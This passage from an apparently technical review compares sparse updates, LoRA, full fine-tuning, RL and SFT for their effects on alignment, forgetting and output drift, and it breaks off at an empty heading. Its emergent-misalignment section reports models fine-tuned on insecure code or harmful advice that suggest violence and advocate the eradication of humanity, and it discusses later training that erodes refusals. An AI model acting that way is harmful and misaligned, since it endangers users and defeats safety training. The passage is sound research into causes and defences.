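To test whether the unchanged weights had mattered during training, they retrained the starting model with the same data and settings, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. After DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning and knowledge tests, against 40.3 for full fine-tuning, and its training loss was lower. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted model solved 72.2% of the MATH-500 problems, against 69.8% for full fine-tuning.

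In both cases, every weight of the restricted model ended within 0.0001 of its value in the fully fine-tuned one. This is weak evidence that the models are similar, because both experiments used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, and AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001, so even before fine-tuning, many weights might have been that close to their fully fine-tuned values.

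The higher scores are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the two models are nearly identical. If they are, the gains are probably noise, because 2.4 points on MATH-500 is 12 problems. Mukherjee and colleagues did not give the scores from before DPO, so the size of the tax is unknown in both runs. A developer could not use this method to avoid full fine-tuning, because finding out which weights to train requires a complete run.

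### How rounding hides small changes

Rounding is a simpler explanation for the sparsity. Developers usually run and train these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02, a typical size for a weight. A weight that starts on one of these values has to move about 0.00006 before it rounds to the next, which takes about 20 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000003.

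Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, considered sparse updates as a possible reason why RL forgets less than SFT. When they repeated their training in 32-bit precision, which records far smaller changes, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical. They therefore looked for another explanation, as the section on output drift describes.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) traced the mechanism behind sparse updates in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. At each step of GRPO, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after the step. Using only the sizes of the weights and of AdamW's steps, they could predict that rounding would hide the change in 95% to 98% of the weights.

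Learning rates partly explain why RL updates look sparse and SFT updates look dense. RL becomes unstable when the steps are too large, so developers use lower rates than in SFT. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, rates above about 0.000005 destabilised training. At such low rates, most weight changes are so small that rounding erases them.

The group that first reported the sparsity now gives a similar explanation. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute the sparsity to very small updates combined with rounding. They also replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW rescales each weight's step, so even weights with tiny gradients move about as far as the others.

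| Qwen3-8B, RL on mathematics | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed by more than 0.00001 | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Directions holding 99% of the update, as a share of the maximum | 88% | 26% |
| Average of six benchmarks | 69.5 | 70.0 |

SGD therefore reached the same scores with a far sparser update that also used fewer directions. This supports the hypothesis's second claim, that full fine-tuning, at least with AdamW, changes more than the task needs. The count excludes changes smaller than 0.00001, so SGD may have moved many other weights by less than that.

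It is less clear whether AdamW's extra changes did any harm. Only one of the six benchmarks, the science test GPQA, was outside mathematics. After training on mathematics, the SGD models matched or beat the AdamW models on GPQA in all six comparisons, but after training on a broader collection of puzzles, they did worse in both comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues did not report scores from before training, so we can't tell whether these differences reflect forgetting.

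### Where the visible changes occur

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the main reply to the rounding objection in *The Path Not Taken*. They accept that the sparsity is superficial but argue that the location of the changes is not. They first remeasured the sparsity with a test suited to bfloat16, because a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can treat two quite different small weights as equal. On their count, 36% to 92% of the weights stayed the same after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. When they raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared.

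They also point out that rounding alone does not determine which weights change. Standard RL software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps can accumulate until they change the rounded value. A weight that still looks the same after hundreds of steps has usually not moved steadily in one direction.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether different RL runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, on different data and with different algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights in one layer that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. This ratio averaged about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.43 for weights chosen at random.

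The changed weights also tended not to be "principal weights", the entries that are largest when a matrix is rebuilt from only its strongest singular directions. SFT tended to change those directions more. The strongest directions also rotated little in models tuned with DPO, so this is not limited to mathematics.

Rounding could also produce some of this pattern. Small weights need smaller steps to reach the next bfloat16 value, so the same small weights would show changes in every run, and large ones rarely would. Zhu and colleagues tried to show that the model's structure guides the changes. They rotated some of its matrices without changing its outputs, and the overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers. But rotation also changes which weights are small, so the result fits either explanation.

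The smaller rotation of the strongest directions is better evidence that RL changes a model differently from SFT, because it doesn't depend on counting unchanged weights. Old abilities were not tested, so this is not evidence that a sparse update prevents forgetting.

### Choosing the weights before training

A mask is useful as a restriction only if it exists before the main training run. The idea has roots in the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match it when trained alone. Mukherjee and colleagues cite Lottery Ticket Adaptation, a 2024 method by Panda and colleagues, as one of the extensions that look for task-specific subnetworks to reduce forgetting.

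A mask from one run might also be partly reusable in another. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They suggest finding a mask with a method that needs less compute, such as DPO, and reusing it for PPO, but they did not try this.

Zhu and colleagues built masks from the starting weights alone, with no trial run. They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with RL, leaving different sets of weights trainable. The table gives the average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

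| Trainable weights | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Smallest | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or smallest | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the non-principal half of the weights worked better than training the principal half, and as well as training a random 74%. Choosing the right weights therefore made up for training a third fewer of them. The differences are small, and two of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but the three masks rank in the same order at both checkpoints.

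None of the masks beat full fine-tuning, so restricting updates reduced learning somewhat. The model limited to principal weights also drifted most slowly from the original model's outputs. It might have kept more of its old abilities as a result, but only because it learned less.

Location also matters for low-rank adapters in RL. PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the strongest singular directions, did no better than ordinary LoRA at the same ranks. Its training often collapsed at higher learning rates, while ordinary LoRA was more stable.

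### The same adapter in different layers

The masks above were tested on mathematics. For preference tuning, the closest comparison comes from Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, who applied LoRA to different layers and held the number of trained values constant. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, adapting only the attention layers. They compared three arrangements:

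- **Middle** put rank-16 adapters in the middle third of the model and froze the rest.
- **Spread** used the same number of trained values but distributed them over every layer, at rank 5 or 6.
- **All** put rank-16 adapters in every layer, which took about three times as many values.

The measure of learning is the DPO loss on preference pairs not used in training. An untrained model has a loss of 0.6931 (the natural logarithm of 2), because it has not yet moved towards either answer. The fifth column below compares each arrangement's reduction in loss from that value with the reduction from adapting every layer at rank 16.

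| Model | Arrangement | Trained values | DPO loss | Improvement, relative to All | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Middle | 3.2 million | 0.6769 | 85% | 0.006 |
| | Spread | 3.2 million | 0.6856 | 40% | 0.003 |
| | All | 10.1 million | 0.6742 | 100% | 0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middle | 4.7 million | 0.6627 | 79% | 0.020 |
| | Spread | 4.7 million | 0.6684 | 64% | 0.020 |
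| | All | 13.6 million | 0.6546 | 100% | 0.060 |

With the same number of trained values, both models learned more when the adapters were concentrated in the middle layers. Three training runs per arrangement were enough to distinguish the two arrangements in each model. Neither model learned much under any arrangement, though. The best result was about 60% of held-out pairs ranked correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

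Chen and colleagues also placed a fixed-size block of adapters at different depths in each model. In Qwen, adapting layers 13 to 21 reduced the loss about 14 times as much as adapting layers 0 to 8. In Llama, the best block reduced it 3.4 times as much as the worst.

Adapting either of two Llama blocks, layers 3 to 13 or layers 9 to 19, led to almost the same loss (0.6584 and 0.6582). But adapting the later block changed the model's output probabilities about a third less, with a KL divergence of 0.030 compared with 0.047. If larger changes in output probabilities predict more forgetting, adapting the later block should cause less forgetting.

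A lower loss did not always mean better answers. Two other language models judged Llama's answers, and both preferred those from the spread-out adapters to those from the middle ones, by a net margin of about 8% of the prompts. For Qwen, one judge preferred the middle adapters' answers by a similar margin and the other found no clear difference. The judges saw answers from only one training run per arrangement, so some of this may be due to chance. Still, this means the middle layers are not reliably the best place for preference tuning.

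Chen and colleagues then trained adapters in every Llama layer and switched some of them off. Switching off the middle third raised the DPO loss but did not detectably change a judge's rating of the answers. Switching off the first third lowered the rating by 0.45 points on a five-point scale. The layers that most reduce the training loss may therefore not be the ones that most improve the answers.

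The study offers little evidence about the alignment tax. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, nearly all the differences between adapter placements were too small to distinguish from zero. In an exploratory test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen scored 31.0% before tuning and between 31.3% and 31.6% afterwards, wherever the adapters were placed. Because tuning did not lower the TruthfulQA score, the test could not show whether placement reduces such a loss. More preference training and a wider set of tests, including translation and reading comprehension, might have revealed a loss.

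The study also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen layers, which can be a strong baseline. Chen and colleagues cite LISA, which freezes most layers at random during training, as having matched or exceeded full fine-tuning with the same memory.

### Location or count?

In these experiments, how well the model learned the new behaviour depended more on which layers were trained than on how many values were trained. Training every layer instead of only the middle third tripled the number of trained values, but increased the improvement in DPO loss by only 17% in Qwen and 26% in Llama. Moving a fixed-size block of trained layers to a different depth made a far larger difference. This holds only while there are enough trained values to learn the task, since low-rank adapters ran out of capacity in supervised training on Tulu3.

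The evidence on the alignment tax also suggests that the location of the trained weights matters more than their number, but there is less of it, and most comes from safety training. In those experiments, adapters of equal size gave different trade-offs between refusal and reasoning depending on which layers they were in. None of the sparse-mask experiments measured the model's existing abilities before and after alignment training. Until one does, the sparse updates seen in preference tuning are a poor argument for freezing weights, because rounding produces much of that sparsity even when training is unrestricted.

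## Where restriction makes alignment worse

Restricting fine-tuning often means the model learns less. Low-rank adapters ran out of capacity on instruction data, and LoRA lowered the reward in preference tuning and gave a small Qwen2 model a poor trade-off between safety and ability. The model might also pick up the style of a good answer without the substance, keep its old prejudices, or lose its new behaviour in later training. Even a very small update can change a model's behaviour on almost every topic, which is dangerous if the training data is bad.

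### Learning how an answer begins

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA at rank 8 with full fine-tuning on five pretrained models, three of them versions of Llama 2. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 326,000 instruction-answer pairs. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers to 800 prompts for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and depth, and human experts checked some of the answers for errors.

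To see what each method had taught, they compared each trained model with the original, one token at a time:

1. The trained model writes an answer, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the original model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and ranks the possible next tokens.
3. If the original model ranks the chosen token first, the token counts as unshifted. If it ranks the token below third, the token counts as shifted.

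After LoRA, the models mostly wrote what the original models would have written. The KL divergence between the tuned and original models was highest in the first 5% of each sentence and then fell sharply, and the shifted tokens were mainly words such as "However" and "typically". After full fine-tuning, the shift was larger, continued through the whole sentence and affected all kinds of words. LoRA's answers hardly improved when the training set grew 52-fold or 326-fold, and varying the rank between 2 and 32 made little difference.

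Ghosh and colleagues conclude that LoRA teaches a model only how to start its answers and what style to use, but they count this in LoRA's favour. LoRA models trained on 1,000 examples gave more factual and useful answers than models fully fine-tuned on 326,000. On medical questions, a LoRA model trained on general instructions beat one fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

Full fine-tuning seemed to make models use facts from the wrong training examples. When asked about the longest and shortest English words, one model used material from an example about the longest basketball tournament. In a sample of false phrases, experts traced 87% to training examples about similar concepts after full fine-tuning, compared with 13.9% after LoRA. These percentages don't measure how many false phrases each method produced.

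The learning rate may explain much of this contrast. Ghosh and colleagues used 0.00005 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method, using Llama-2-7B and Tülu-v2-mix, a model and dataset that also appear in the Ghosh study. They chose a rate twice as high for LoRA at rank 256 and one tenth as high for full fine-tuning. Other settings differed between the studies, so the best rates may differ too. But a lower rate for LoRA and a higher one for full fine-tuning would both push the results in the direction that Ghosh and colleagues reported, with LoRA learning little and full fine-tuning doing damage.

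When learning rates were tuned separately, LoRA learned more than style from this dataset. At rank 256 it learned as much mathematics as full fine-tuning did, and only the rank-16 adapter learned less.

Shallow changes also occur without LoRA. Ghosh and colleagues note that chat models trained with RLHF in earlier work resembled their own LoRA models more than their fully fine-tuned ones. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports a related weakness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta aligned without a small adapter. Forbidding commas cut the model's average answer from 685 tokens to 297 and the number of distinct content words by 41%. The study concludes that instruction tuning partly teaches a narrow set of answer templates, and that answers lose much of their content when the model can't use those templates.

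Defenders of restriction can argue that LoRA's changes should be shallow because the model's knowledge comes from pretraining. This argument is good when the pretrained model already knows the right answer. Even then, the LoRA models could have done better, since Meta's chat version of Llama 2 outscored every model that Ghosh and colleagues trained. They attribute its lead to RLHF or to better and more plentiful data.

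### Toxicity and fairness

Staying close to the pretrained model is a disadvantage when the aim is to remove something it learned in pretraining. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, collected toxic completions that Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B wrote for prompts about gender and sexual orientation. They then fine-tuned the original models on harmless alternatives, five per completion, written by another model. LoRA at low ranks left most of the toxic behaviour in place, while full fine-tuning removed most of it. The KL divergence from the original model rose with LoRA rank and was much larger still under full fine-tuning.

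The low-rank models may have trained too little. Das and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00005, and made a single pass through the data in batches of 256 examples, which left few training steps. A LoRA update starts at zero, so an adapter that has barely trained leaves the model almost as toxic as before, whatever its rank. A higher learning rate or a longer run would show whether rank 2 is too small for this task.

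They also report that low ranks widen the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups. The groups in these experiments were positive and negative texts, such as film reviews, and were unrelated to who wrote them. The effect depended on the model. On SST2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, GPT-2's accuracy gap was 17.4 points at rank 2 and 8.8 under full fine-tuning. For the larger OPT-1.3B, the corresponding gaps were 6.9 and 7.4 points.

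Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, tested fairness between groups of people, using LoRA models that performed about as well overall as fully fine-tuned ones. Their tasks included detecting hate speech, classifying faces and translating from Turkish, whose pronouns do not mark gender. They found no consistent pattern of LoRA making models less fair. With one small image model, LoRA was less accurate at estimating Black people's ages, but the difference disappeared with a stronger pretrained model. Rank had little effect once it was high enough for the model to do the task well.

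Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, was also about equal for the two methods. LoRA's confidence clustered near 0 and 1, though, which Ding and colleagues read as a sign of overconfidence. LoRA's weaker learning was an advantage in one case. When the translation data contained gender stereotypes, Llama-2-7B absorbed less of the bias with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, although Mistral-7B absorbed about the same amount with both.

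Fairness tests can mislead. When Ding and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B yes-or-no questions about the gender of 50,000 reviewers, the fully fine-tuned model chose "Yes" more than 99% of the time and the LoRA model chose "No" 99% of the time. Rewording the questions so that the opposite answer meant the same thing did not change these preferences. The models were favouring a word, and anyone who used only one wording would have mistaken that for a view about gender.

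Das and colleagues found that low rank did harm, while Ding and colleagues found no consistent harm. The results differ mostly because Ding's models had learned about equally well, whereas Das's had learned different amounts. The evidence on needless refusals slightly favours restriction, since Coalson and Hong's LoRA models refused fewer harmless requests than their fully fine-tuned ones.

Some parts of alignment may also need more training than others. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each value separately and using the smallest intervention that works, which is a prompt where that is enough, and LoRA or full fine-tuning for values that prompts cannot shift. The paper reports that this steers models more efficiently than training on everything, without reducing general ability. On this view, developers can sensibly start with a tight restriction,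 provided that they check each behaviour and loosen the restriction where the model has not changed.

### Whether compact alignment lasts

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model again for another purpose, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this also happens with LoRA. Alignment stored in a small update might be especially easy to lose.

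Linear algebra only partly supports this worry. Let Δ be the alignment update to an n × n matrix and E a later update with the same Frobenius norm. If E points in a random direction, its component along Δ is typically about 1/n of Δ's norm, or 0.02% for n = 4096, whatever the rank of Δ. Rank matters if E happens to act in the same direction as the strongest part of Δ. A rank-1 E could then cancel all of a rank-1 Δ, but only 1/s of the squared norm of a Δ with stable rank s. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured stable ranks of about 40 to 100 after full fine-tuning on refusals, which would put this share at 1% to 2.5%.

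High-rank weight changes may still offer little protection, because refusal seems to depend on only a few directions in the model's internal states. Later training that disturbs those directions could weaken refusal, regardless of how the model learned it.

The closest experimental support for the worry comes from Shuttleworth and colleagues, who saw rapid forgetting when they merged one adapter after another into RoBERTa. But the later updates were low-rank too, so the forgetting could have come from the way they overwrote the model rather than from fragility in what the earlier adapters had taught it.

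In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on harmful and safe financial advice, using LoRA at rank 1 and at rank 32. About 40 safe examples restored good behaviour, and the rank-1 model then stayed aligned through another round of harmful data. However, the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the harmful data could misalign the model again. They did not run full fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger update would have lasted longer.

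The data used in later training matters a great deal. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters for fields such as medicine and law, starting from pretrained models that had never learned to refuse. Attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time with adapters trained only on the field's own data, and 1.4% when the data also included safety examples. Both kinds of adapter were low-rank, so limited size did not prevent a model from learning both safety and a field. Since these models had no refusals to lose, this is evidence about learning alignment rather than keeping it.

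Arazzi and colleagues also compared each unsafe adapter with its safe counterpart and found that the differences pointed in almost unrelated directions from one field to the next. Developers therefore probably cannot make every adapter safe by adding the same small correction.

A direct test of durability would align two copies of a model equally well, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, then give both the same harmless training and compare how much alignment each loses. Until someone runs this test, the claim that compact alignment is more fragile remains plausible but unproven.

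### Small updates with broad effects

Research on emergent misalignment has shown that even a rank-1 adapter trained on one narrow subject can affect a model's behavior elsewhere. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity.

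Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with a single rank-1 adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Rao and colleagues reproduced it at ranks 1 and 32 using the harmful financial advice. Their models gave misaligned answers to harmless questions, but StrongREJECT, which tests responses to harmful requests, showed no strong sign of a problem. Most comparisons of safety training rely on such tests, so they could miss this failure.

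The formula for a rank-1 update shows why its effects can be so broad. If the update is s·uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1, then an input x changes the matrix's output by

s(v · x)u

A rank-1 update makes every change along the same direction u, but it doesn't limit the size s or how many inputs have a non-zero v · x. If v picks out something present in nearly every prompt, and later layers respond to u by producing harmful answers, the update changes almost all of the model's behavior.

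A small example shows how training can lead there. Suppose each prompt has two features. The first is 1 for every prompt, and the second is 1 only for medical prompts. All the training prompts are medical, so x is always (1, 1), and training has to shift the output by one unit along u. Let v absorb the size s, so the requirement is v · x = 1.

| Direction v | Shift on medical prompts | Shift on other prompts |
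|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | ½ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

In this example, all three solutions fit the training data perfectly and have rank 1, so a rank limit cannot distinguish between them. Gradient descent that starts from no change ends at (½, ½), and the model behaves half as badly on every other subject as on the trained one. Adding ordinary prompts on which the output should stay the same leaves (0, 1) as the only solution, which confines the bad behaviour to the trained subject.

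### When low rank increases misalignment

A low rank may sometimes make the misbehaviour broader. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and separately on harmful medical advice. They asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. The table gives the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned, from one training run per entry.

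| Training method | Insecure code | Harmful medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | – |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 25.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 22.1% |

When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, misalignment fell steadily as the LoRA rank rose, and almost vanished under full fine-tuning. Misalignment stayed at or below 0.75% in all five repetitions of full fine-tuning, while LoRA at rank 32 produced clear misalignment in four of five.

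Drake and Eberstadt explain this with a "persona" direction in the model's internal states, which exists before fine-tuning and makes answers more malicious when strengthened. Writing insecure code is a specialised skill, and a low-rank adapter may have too little capacity to build it separately. Strengthening the persona takes less capacity and also reduces the training loss. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build the skill without strengthening the persona. If they are right, extra trainable capacity confines the change to the trained task in this case, the opposite of what the surplus hypothesis predicts.

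The trend across ranks may also reflect how thoroughly the adapters learned the task, since every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the trend to rank and extent of training together. The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning is harder to dismiss. Full fine-tuning ended with a higher training loss than LoRA, and with the same software and learning rate, LoRA at rank 32 still gave 3.5% misaligned answers, against 0.12% for full fine-tuning. Shrinking the full update with a weight penalty did not produce the effect either, which suggests that update size was not responsible.

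This result is narrow, though. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 showed no peak at low rank, and harmful medical advice misaligned the 32-billion-parameter model under both methods. The medical result is compatible with Drake and Eberstadt's account, because openly harmful advice may make a model misbehave generally even when it has enough capacity.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also look more alike in smaller models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked how fine-tuning shifts the internal states of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking. The main direction of the shift was nearly the same at LoRA ranks 4, 16 and 128, and full fine-tuning on dangerous data moved the models in nearly the same direction as LoRA. In contrast, in Drake and Eberstadt's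 main measurement on the 32-billion-parameter model, LoRA on insecure code moved the internal states towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved them away from it. This difference may be specific to their model and data.

Misalignment rates from different studies are not directly comparable. Domingues and colleagues warn that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that some tests count lost ability as misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt scored all their models the same way, so the difference in rates between their two methods is more informative than any single rate.

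Changing the learning schedule does not seem to be an easy way to prevent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules, looking for one that fitted the narrow data equally well but left the model better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. The model's internal states before fine-tuning did help to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, so the outcome depends partly on the model's state before training.

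A better defence of low rank is that changing the training data can remove misalignment without adding capacity. Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested, so the data no longer implied malice, a method called inoculation. At the same rank of 32, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero and stayed at zero in two further runs.

They also tried a further restriction, removing the persona direction from the model's internal states during LoRA training on insecure code. With this restriction, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. With the harmful medical advice, steering the model away from the same kind of direction during full fine-tuning backfired. Misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4%, apparently because training compensated by strengthening the persona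 further.

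## Drift in the model's outputs as a rival explanation

In many of the experiments so far, forgetting changed while the number of trainable values stayed the same. Lower learning rates reduced it, and so did training data in the model's own words. A rival explanation is that a model forgets more the further training moves its output probabilities, regardless of how many weights are trainable. LoRA would then help only when it keeps those probabilities closer to the original model's.

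### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues made the main case for this view by comparing SFT with RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a seven-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For SFT, they used mathematics solutions from DeepSeek R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on six general benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

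One study compared RL and SFT by training dozens of models with different settings and drawing a trade-off curve for each method. With RL, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the forward KL divergence on the new task:

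E_x[ Σ_y π₀(y|x) log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ) ]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned model, x is a prompt from the new task and y is a possible answer. The value is large when the fine-tuned model has almost stopped giving answers that the original gave often. The penalty in RLHF uses reverse KL, which compares the same two models in the opposite order. Developers can estimate forward KL without data from old tasks. In the language models, a curve fitted to forward KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

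### A toy task with several right answers

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy version. In ParityMNIST, the input is a picture of a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity is a correct answer. For a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They first trained a three-layer network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became on the clothing pictures.

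RL rewarded any answer with the right parity, while SFT trained the network to output particular labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Both methods can reach full accuracy, but this kind of SFT also makes the network stop giving correct answers it used to give. Shenfeld and colleagues used about 500 models per method to test how well different measures of change predicted forgetting.

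| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34, 0.58 and 0.58 |

The results for RL and for two sets of SFT labels fell on the same curve when plotted against forward KL. The figures for weight changes come only from this small network, so KL may not predict the results better than weight changes by the same margin in language models.

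Drift and forgetting could be correlated because harder training increases both. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the SFT labels. For each picture, they considered the answer probabilities that give weight only to correct answers, calculated which were closest to the network's original ones, and drew labels from those. This "oracle" SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers it trains the model to give, and SFT can have the same advantage with the right data.

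### Why RL stays close to the original model

Suppose a model gives answer a with probability 0.6 and answers b and c with probability 0.2 each. Only a and b are correct. The table shows three ways the model could become fully correct, with the reverse KL of each from the original model.

| Outcome | a | b | c | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest correct outcome | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
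| Always answers a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always answers b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

In the nearest outcome, the model never answers c and is still three times as likely to answer a as b. Sampling answers from the original model and discarding the wrong ones gives exactly these probabilities. SFT on examples by someone who always writes b would move the model about seven times as far.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient, the family of RL methods that includes GRPO, reaches the nearest fully correct outcome available to the model. Their proof treats training as repeated rounds of keeping the model's correct answers and fitting the model to them. It makes several assumptions:

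- There are finitely many possible answers, each either right or wrong.
- The model can represent a fully correct outcome.
- Each round fits the retained answers almost perfectly.
- The model's possible output distributions form an exponential family, a class with a convenient geometry.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy the last assumption. The proof also requires the model to give every answer some probability, but a fully correct model gives wrong answers zero probability, so the theorem can hold only in the limit.

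Real policy gradient takes small steps instead of completing each fit, and a calculation that is not in the paper shows how this can change where training ends. Suppose the model has a separate score for each answer. Each step then changes an answer's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the example the average reward is 0.8, so the score for a rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the score for b by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ratio of a to b grows beyond three to one, and after enough steps the model almost always answers a. RL then ends at a KL of 0.51 instead of 0.22, which is still far closer than SFT on b. The theorem gives a good reason to expect RL to stay close, but ordinary RL may not find the closest solution.

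### Tests on other models and tasks

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that models forget less with RL than with SFT, using Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and tested it on the other tasks. They compared GRPO with SFT on answers from a larger Llama model and with Self-SFT, which used correct answers written by the original model. The table shows the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points, and the forward KL for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

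| New task | Self-SFT, loss | Self-SFT, KL | SFT, loss | SFT, KL | GRPO, loss | GRPO, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 | −0.6 | 70.6 |

On every task, GRPO had the lowest KL and forgot the least. But KL often failed to predict which of the two kinds of SFT would forget more, and it is a poor guide to forgetting across tasks. GRPO on Countdown had a higher KL than SFT on IFEval, yet it forgot nothing while SFT lost 26.2 points.

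Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. A straight line would explain about 27% of the variation, well below the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues obtained with a curve. Combining tasks may have weakened the relationship, because KL summed over a whole answer tends to be larger for longer answers. Each estimate also came from only 100 examples.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) gives another mixed result. On one dataset, models with a higher KL had usually forgotten more, but on BioASQ the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six data points, so neither result is strong.

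The theorem implies that training on the original model's own correct answers should do little damage, because those answers come from the nearest fully correct outcome. Yet the Llama model lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, and its KL was almost ten times as high as with GRPO. Training must have moved the model far from the distribution that produced its data. When Chen and colleagues instead generated new answers from the current Qwen model at the start of each epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting.

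They also ruled out the explicit KL penalty as the main reason for RL's advantage, because removing it from GRPO made little difference except in Llama models trained on IFEval. In their simulations with simple probability distributions, however, RL still began to lose old knowledge when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

### What new-task KL can miss

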